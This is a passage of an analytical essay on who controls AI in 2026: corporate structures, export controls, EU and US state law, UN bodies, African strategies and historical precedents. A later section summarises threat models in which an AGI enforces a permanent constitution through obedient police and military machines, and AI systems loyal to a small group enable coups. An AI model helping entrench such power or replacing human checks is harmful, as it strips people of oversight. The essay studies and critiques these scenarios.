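A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has formal control of OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. When this structure took effect in October 2025, the foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and current and former employees and investors held the rest.

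The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee oversees safety practices throughout the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed the restructuring, says the non-profit can halt a model's release. That would let people outside the company's management block a release. But when the new structure took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI promised that a second foundation director would leave the company's board within a year. The foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked in government, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

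Outsiders helped to preserve this arrangement. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. State law gave both attorneys general authority over the charity and the company, much as American regulators had authority over AT&T. Users and other members of the public could only lobby these officials.

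### What governments control

The United States has its strongest influence over other countries' AI through chips. American firms design most advanced chips, and chipmakers abroad rely on American tools and software. Since October 2022 Washington has required licences to export the most advanced chips to China, including many made outside the United States. It has tightened and loosened these rules several times.

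Other countries have had little part in US decisions about AI chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a system that would have given 18 allies almost unrestricted access to advanced chips and limited how many most other countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before most of it took effect. Other governments could lobby Washington, but they had no vote on either decision.

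China can regulate AI within its borders and requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. It can also block exports of its own technology, as it could with TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The American and Chinese governments discussed AI at summits in 2026 and agreed to a dialogue on it. Either government can block an agreement between them, and no third country takes part in the talks.

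The European Union has no company among the few that lead the field, but it can make rules for any of them that want European customers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also order a model off the European market.

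The American states of California, New York and Illinois have also passed AI laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. California's penalty is at most $1 million for each violation, a much weaker threat than the EU's, which could reach €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

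California can make a company keep its promises, but the company chooses most of them. State AI laws are also vulnerable to federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those that his administration considered too burdensome.

Kim argues that governments can set the terms on which AI enters society without building models themselves. She cites the 1990s, when governments decided how to assess the risks of genetically modified crops and who had to prove they were safe. The European and American laws broadly follow that approach. But regulators could test a crop before anyone planted it, while even AI companies do not fully understand what a new model will be able to do.

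### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The vote passes the first test of effective authority, since the majority acted over the objection of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, but it fails the second because it did not change who owned models or chips. The panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy, and no company has to follow its findings.

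The panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's central difficulty is that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the panel's two chairs, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Such a warning may influence governments, especially those without experts of their own.

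The Dialogue first met in Geneva the following week. Governments, companies, academics and civil society had two days to discuss AI governance, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The meeting was designed to produce a chairs' summary, not binding decisions. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. New chairs are preparing the second Dialogue.

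Developing countries wanted these bodies and helped to design them. Tony Oweke, who wrote *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* for the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 of them in the UN's AI negotiations. Chesterman, the principal researcher for an earlier UN advisory body on AI, recalls that in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. As at the ITU, a majority found it easier to create an institution than to fund it.

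### Summits, standards and China's proposal

A separate series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on safety. Chesterman reports that many attendees found the 2025 Paris meeting closer to a trade show. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. The host government largely sets the agenda, and the declarations are not legally binding.

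In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, as an alternative to the institutions that Western governments set up. China joined many of those institutions late, but it would be a founder of this one. How much power each member has would depend partly on the voting rules.

CircleID reports that the ITU has made AI standards a priority for the next four years, emphasizing security and systems that work together. Members' equal votes count for less on standards, because the ITU's technical standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. A standard could still matter if many governments required it in the AI systems they buy.

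### The 118 countries

In 2024 the UN's advisory body compared seven prominent international initiatives on AI, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from the British summit. The United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan had joined all seven. Another 68 UN members had joined at least one, and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none.

Every UN member can now attend the Global Dialogue, so all of them have a place in at least one international discussion of AI. The earlier count of 118 excluded countries is not directly comparable with today's zero, because it was based on seven initiatives, several of them one-off declarations that a country can hardly join now. The count also did not measure control, since most of the seven were non-binding and a country that had joined all of them might still have had only a voice.

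*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) suggests that the most important divide may be between public and private power rather than between rich and poor countries. Italy joined all seven initiatives, but it has no more say than Kenya over when OpenAI releases a model, except through the EU. That exception is large because the companies would be reluctant to lose the EU market, and Kenya belongs to no comparable bloc.

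### African governments

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined 35 speeches and statements on AI issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African countries and the African Union. It also rated the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union. All 14 strategies placed great emphasis on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's received a high rating for their attention to safety, and six received a low one.

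Most of the safety passages dealt with disinformation, privacy, biased software and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about the concentration of power in a few companies or states, or about dependence on technology built elsewhere. They suggest this is because governments short of money put schools and electricity first, existing regulators know how to handle a privacy complaint but not a shift in global power, and large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

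The ratings rest on the two researchers' own reading of the documents, and a government may promise more in a strategy than it can carry out. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored fairly well on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample covers the more active countries.

Africa's formal position in the specialised bodies is weak. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Iluobe and Selvan cite a 2024 estimate that the continent produces less than 0.5 percent of the world's machine-learning and language models. They urge African governments to take part in the safety forums before the rules are settled. Taking part would probably make those governments more persuasive there, but would not give them a vote on what a company in San Francisco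 releases.

African states have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly and the legal power to regulate AI at home, but their rules are difficult to enforce. A company that disliked one country's rules could stop offering its models there and lose little, while users and businesses in that country would lose a service they had come to rely on.

### How much authority each group has

The table gives the highest degree of authority that each group held at the start of December 2026.

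| Group | Highest degree | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Rule | Most shareholder votes |
| Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation | Rule, partly on paper | Who sits on the board |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | Vote | Shareholder matters, usually without effect |
| Developers and users | Voice | Requests within the company's limits |
| United States | Rule | Its companies and the export of advanced chips |
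| China | Rule | Its own companies and market |
| European Union | Rule | Models offered in Europe |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Rule | Mainly safety plans and incident reports |
| Most other governments | Rule at home, voice or vote abroad | Local use of AI, and UN and ITU decisions |
| UN scientific panel | Voice | Evidence for governments |
| People without internet access | None directly | Represented only by their governments |

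Developers and users can direct a model's work but have no authority over its rules. They can switch to another company's model, which puts some pressure on each company, but the new company also writes its own rules. The people in the last row, more than two billion by the estimate Chesterman cites, don't have even that choice. He notes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on it.

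## Do the precedents carry over to AI?

Anyone who predicts from this history that a few companies and governments will keep control of AI has to make four claims:

1. In communications, founding allocations lasted where certain conditions held.
2. Those conditions were the reason they lasted.
3. AI meets the same conditions today.
4. Nothing new about AI changes the way they work.

If one of these is wrong, the prediction could still come true, but the history would not be a good reason to expect it.

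The first claim holds only for some allocations. Postel's choices still largely determine who runs the root servers, and American commercial stations kept the AM band. But Britain lost its dominance over long-distance messages, and AT&T lost its national monopoly. Sometimes the arrangement survived but the people in charge changed, as when the hierarchy of internet names outlived the American contract. Anyone making a prediction about AI therefore has to specify what will last. Companies might keep writing the rules for their models after the United States has lost its hold on advanced chips, or the United States might keep that hold after companies have stopped writing the rules.

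It is harder to show that the conditions caused the outcomes. Founders kept control of the internet's root, which was hard to leave, but had to share power over satellites, which were easier to leave, so the difficulty of leaving probably mattered. But Intelsat's members won their majority before most of the alternatives existed, and the United States gave up its contract for the root while nobody had an alternative to it, so at most the conditions made lasting control more likely.

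### Five features of AI

Five features help to explain why some founders kept control and others lost it:

| Feature | In the earlier cases | AI in late 2026 | Does it favour the founders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resource that everyone must use | Protected ICANN's root | No common root for models | No |
| High cost of entry | Protected Bell's local lines | Very high for the best models, low for running an open one | Yes, at the top |
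| A good outside option for latecomers | Missing for names, better for satellites | Open models some months behind | Partly |
| New territory still to allot | Helped American educators on FM | Many new uses, none of them reserved | Probably |
| Public law that reaches the owners | Broke up AT&T, could not bind ITU members | Strong in the US, China and the EU, weak elsewhere | Yes, against most countries |

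An internet address has to lead everyone to the same place, so the internet needs one list of names. AI models do not have to agree with each other. A hospital can use one company's model while its suppliers use another's, without either losing anything. Chris McElroy, a veteran of several internet governance working groups, raised this difference in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* (February 2026). Mark Datysgeld replied in the comments that anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can adapt the model and run it independently. He thought it more useful to ask where the chokepoints are, such as the supply of computing power, and whether people could get around them, which he suspected they could.

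Customers may still find it hard to leave an AI company for another reason. According to Brookings, competition is reducing profits on AI models, so the companies that make them are building them into office software and phones. A firm that has trained its staff on one company's assistant and connected its records to it will find switching expensive, much as offices that had hired QWERTY typists found it expensive to change keyboards.

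The cost of building the best models favours the founders more clearly than any other feature of AI. Anthropic's commitments for computing power alone run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Public institutions had fallen behind long before those commitments. Chesterman reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-military AI research at universities, and that Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. About 70 percent of people with new doctorates in AI go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago.

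Chips, however, lose their value within years, while a telephone line could earn money for decades, so the leaders in AI have to keep spending to stay ahead. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a single breakthrough in cheap training could upset any policy that depends on keeping AI scarce. Shortwave upset long-distance radio in a similar way, at a twentieth of the cost of the giant stations.

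### What an open model is worth

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the AI available to the public was at most a few months behind the most advanced. Datysgeld writes that a home computer with a good graphics card can run models that handle a wide range of tasks, legal and illegal. In his view, the bots plaguing the internet in 2026 run on copies of the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, which no government can recall.

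Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks people expect too much of open AI models. Open-source software arguably spread power, because programmers could reuse and change it. In *Reframing Impact* (2026), she argues that companies claim the same reputation for AI models, although the benefits of open-source software do not neatly carry over to them. She accepts that a business may find it useful to run a model on its own machines.

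A downloaded model also doesn't improve after its release. Anyone who relies on it needs a company to train the next one and give it away, and the company can stop at any time. This might not matter to a school, but it would matter to a government that fears attacks by newer models, even if its own model were only a few months old.

Leaving a company also has a different effect from leaving an association of states. Japan's threat to take its money elsewhere won it votes in the World Bank. Customers who can switch to an open model get lower prices, but no company has to offer them a say in its rules. Even excellent alternatives might therefore help more people use AI without giving them authority over it.

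The American government would find it hard to ban the release of open models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that such a rule would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it is published, which American courts rarely allow. But they also think the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights, which would make the rule easier to defend.

The US government lost a similar fight over encryption. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, it restricted exports of the technology, proposed guaranteed government access to encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his own encryption software. Protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts. Court rulings and government decisions eventually rolled the restrictions back.

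### New uses and the reach of the law

Outsiders did best in radio when a band was opening, and AI keeps opening new uses. But nobody has reserved any of these uses the way the FCC reserved FM channels for education. Brookings proposes something closer to the telephone companies' duty to connect. Companies that control computing power, models or the default settings on devices would have to offer them to rivals on fair terms. That would let newcomers compete, though it would not guarantee them anything.

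AI chips are easier to control by law than model weights, because customs officers can stop a shipment but anyone can copy a file. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, the RAND researcher Vermeer (2024) compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found physical things much easier to control than information. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, but doubt that these controls do much to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

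Even a government with authority over a company may not find out when something goes wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) warns that the European duty to report serious incidents has important limits. American state laws may be even less suited to some of these incidents.

Using the law can also strengthen the founders. The US government and Anthropic have restricted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised fears of cyberattacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects that such limits leave control with a few powerful companies while governments underfund defences against such attacks.

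McElroy, a former building contractor, gives a more ordinary example from Philadelphia, which received $60 million of federal money to repair old houses and had to let anyone bid for the work. The city then made contractors wait a year for payment, which only large firms could afford. Telephone regulators protected Bell in much the same way for decades, and safety rules for AI could also shut out smaller companies if only the largest can pay for the required tests.

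AI therefore only partly meets the conditions for lasting control. Founders have a financial advantage and are beyond the reach of most governments, but no AI model is as hard to avoid as the internet's root zone. This suggests a small and changing group of leaders, unless AI changes how founders keep power.

### The argument that AI will lock power in

Founders in the earlier cases needed other people's cooperation. Postel could redirect most of the internet's root servers only because eight operators did as he asked, and Comsat needed European post offices to complete its calls. The operators and post offices could refuse, which gave them bargaining power. In future, machines might do such work, including that of police and soldiers, and might never refuse.

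The philosopher William MacAskill develops this possibility in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He assumes that companies will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental work people can, within the lifetime of people alive today. He borrows his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who use the word for a moment after which the outcome is much less uncertain. By that definition, the founder in the urn model locks in its majority gradually, as places accumulate.

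MacAskill imagines a country, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the text, and build every police and military machine to obey it. It could also store copies of the AGI in several places, and reload the original to check whether later systems were still faithful as they learned and changed. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

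Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems loyal to one person or a small group replaced them, that check would be gone.

MacAskill argues that constant change throughout history doesn't rule out a permanent arrangement, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. Rulers die, make mistakes, face rebellions and lose to foreign rivals, and AI could remove or reduce each of these dangers. New technology did much to dislodge the founders of cable and satellite systems, but it would stop surprising anyone once people had invented nearly everything that can be invented.

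He also thinks rulers could reach permanent control in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses the time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. If its risk of losing power is 10 percent in every period, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and the chance keeps falling after that. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the chance never drops below about 81 percent. The argument therefore depends on the risk shrinking quickly, and nobody has observed a government for which it did.

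A small lead could also grow if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose a leader's systems double in ability in six months, then again in three months, then again in six weeks, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader is twice as capable as the rival after six months and nearly five times as capable after ten and a half months, when the leader has doubled three times and the rival is three-quarters of the way through its first doubling. An open model that is always six months behind would be a good alternative at first but a poor one within a year.

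One weakness is that the plan needs an AI system to follow a complicated text reliably for centuries, and OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully follow even the company's own rules. Another is that people would probably resist. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two other accounts, in which people lose control to AI step by step, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects fear of AI to produce political conflict before the technology is complete. The same objection applies to MacAskill's constitution, although it is weaker once the machines are in place.

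Even if MacAskill is right that some allocation of control will become permanent, today's leaders may not benefit from it. A government could take control of the companies first and remove their founders. Kapoor and Narayanan already worry about signs that Washington wants to control what AI companies release, including its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

MacAskill also considers unclaimed star systems. If these are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles one could keep it indefinitely. He notes that giving star systems to whoever arrives first would favour the groups that are most powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest. The ITU's members faced the same choice over satellite positions, but satellite operators can still move to a different orbit.

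### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing an AI method, turning it into products and getting organisations to change how they work as separate steps. The last step took decades with earlier technologies. Their main example comes from Paul David, the economist who told the QWERTY story. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much only after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around production lines.

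On this view, people and organisations stay in control of AI, and governments have time to respond as problems appear. For example, regulators introduced new limits on trading after automated trading was thought to have contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

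That survey is more than two years old, and AI systems have since learned to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are also longest in places such as hospitals, where mistakes are dangerous. AI companies can use their models in their own research much sooner, and the race for control takes place in that research. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

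A slow pace would not necessarily help latecomers either. It gives regulators time, but it also gives founders time to win customers and political allies, as Bell did. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans will keep control of AI, but that leaves open which humans. They expect AI to bring some of the same harms as earlier technologies in capitalist societies, including inequality.

The rapid turnover among AI companies is better evidence against lock-in. Anthropic, now one of the leaders, was founded in 2021. But early rivals do not always last. Western Union competed with Bell in telephones until it agreed to leave the business in 1879.

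The newcomers in AI have also depended on older companies. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic. Brookings notes that the online platforms' monopoly profits paid for much of AI's development. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* likewise treats AI as a matter of power concentrated in large technology firms. Incumbents could keep lasting control without automated policing if every successful challenger needed their money or data centres. The leading laboratories could then change every few years while much of the power stayed with the incumbents.

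### ICANN as a model for AI

People who want to share power over AI often look for an existing institution to copy. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, presents ICANN as a success for polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority share the work. He relies on principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that managed their own shared resources, such as fisheries. One of them is graduated sanctions, under which penalties start small and increase with repeated offences. ICANN does well on some of Ostrom's principles, since many of the people subject to its rules help to write them, but it does badly on sanctions because it has no procedure for removing a root server operator that performs poorly.

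Chesterman thinks we can learn little from the comparison. He was reviewing a book by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, who admires the patient work of ICANN's meetings. He grants that ICANN may be a model of open deliberation, but says it handles an "exceptionally narrow" range of disputes, all about unique identifiers on the internet.

Sophia Bekele, who lost the contest for "africa", agrees that the remit is too narrow and also objects to how ICANN treats those who challenge it. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (March 2026), she describes a company that applied for "inc", "llc" and "llp" and won its independent review. ICANN had to pay the company $235,000 in fees but did not give it the names. A dispute over "persiangulf" lasted eleven years, until the panel dismissed it in January 2026 because the company that brought it had dissolved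 in 2018, which nobody involved had noticed for almost eight years.

Bekele directed her article at Charles Mok, a longtime ICANN participant who she believed was recommending it as a model for AI. Mok replied that he had meant the opposite. The one lesson he would take from the internet was that ICANN included civil society from the start, however imperfectly, and AI governance has not. Bekele goes further, arguing for a new institution that can investigate staff conduct and in which poorer countries help write the rules.

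Both critics are right about the remit, and Harré's comparison doesn't account for the greater power an AI body would need. ICANN can get by with little power to compel anyone because nearly everybody wants the same list of names. An AI body would have to tell companies what they may not build, and a company that refused could carry on by itself. The body would need to use chips, law or money to enforce its decisions, and ICANN has little experience with any of these.

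Vermeer suggests choosing a governance model based on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs large resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, a body like the one for nuclear energy might work. If the risks are minimal, an arrangement like the internet's could be enough. AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain might call for the approach used for genetic engineering. He advises caution about copying the rules on encryption. The growing ability of open models suggests that AI may be both dangerous and easy to obtain, while the cost of the best models points towards the nuclear approach. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds several that combine parts of different institutions and others that predict a patchwork of overlapping bodies.

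### Too few cases, and too little time

Even a perfect match between AI and an earlier technology would be weak evidence, because there are only four communication systems to compare. If founders generally kept control of only 47 percent of such systems, they would still keep control of all four about one time in twenty. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and four systems can show at most four of them. Splitting the systems into separate disputes gives more examples, but they are not independent, because the United States was a leading party in most of them and the ITU governed both telephones and radio.

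People also tend to choose examples they already know. Vermeer picked his four partly because they differ from each other, but mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI. The choice of examples can change the conclusion. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Adding nuclear weapons to the list would make founders look stronger, and adding encryption would make them look weaker. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish nuclear weapons from AI on the grounds that the need for uranium is hard to get around, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They may be right, but it is easy to find a difference between two technologies after seeing how both turned out.

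Jedlička regards such analogies as a way to notice recurring patterns and does not expect AI to repeat any one of them. Used this way, the cases can suggest what to look for, such as a cheaper technology or a supplier nobody can replace, but they can't show how likely an outcome is.

The greatest difference between these precedents and AI may be time. Developing countries needed 24 years to win their development bureau at the ITU. The American government oversaw internet names for 18 years after ICANN's creation. Māori waited 38 years between their first claim and the promise of a share of new spectrum. *Radical Optionality* (2026) starts from the possibility that AI as important as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. It argues that governments need years to build the ability to oversee such a technology, so they cannot wait until it exists to begin.

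Acting early also has a drawback. Chesterman cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, a government could control it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, control has become expensive. Platform regulation followed this pattern. Congress protected platforms from lawsuits in 1996, and the EU's main law on content moderation came more than 25 years later.

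Some changes in the earlier cases were fast. Shortwave took most of the cable traffic to India and Australia within six months, but Americans got a free choice of telephone attachments only after 31 years of complaints and rulings. The fast changes mostly came from new technology and benefited whoever could build it. The slow ones came from votes, courts and regulators, which people without their own engineers had to rely on. Faster progress in AI could bring more of the fast changes without speeding up votes, courts or regulators.
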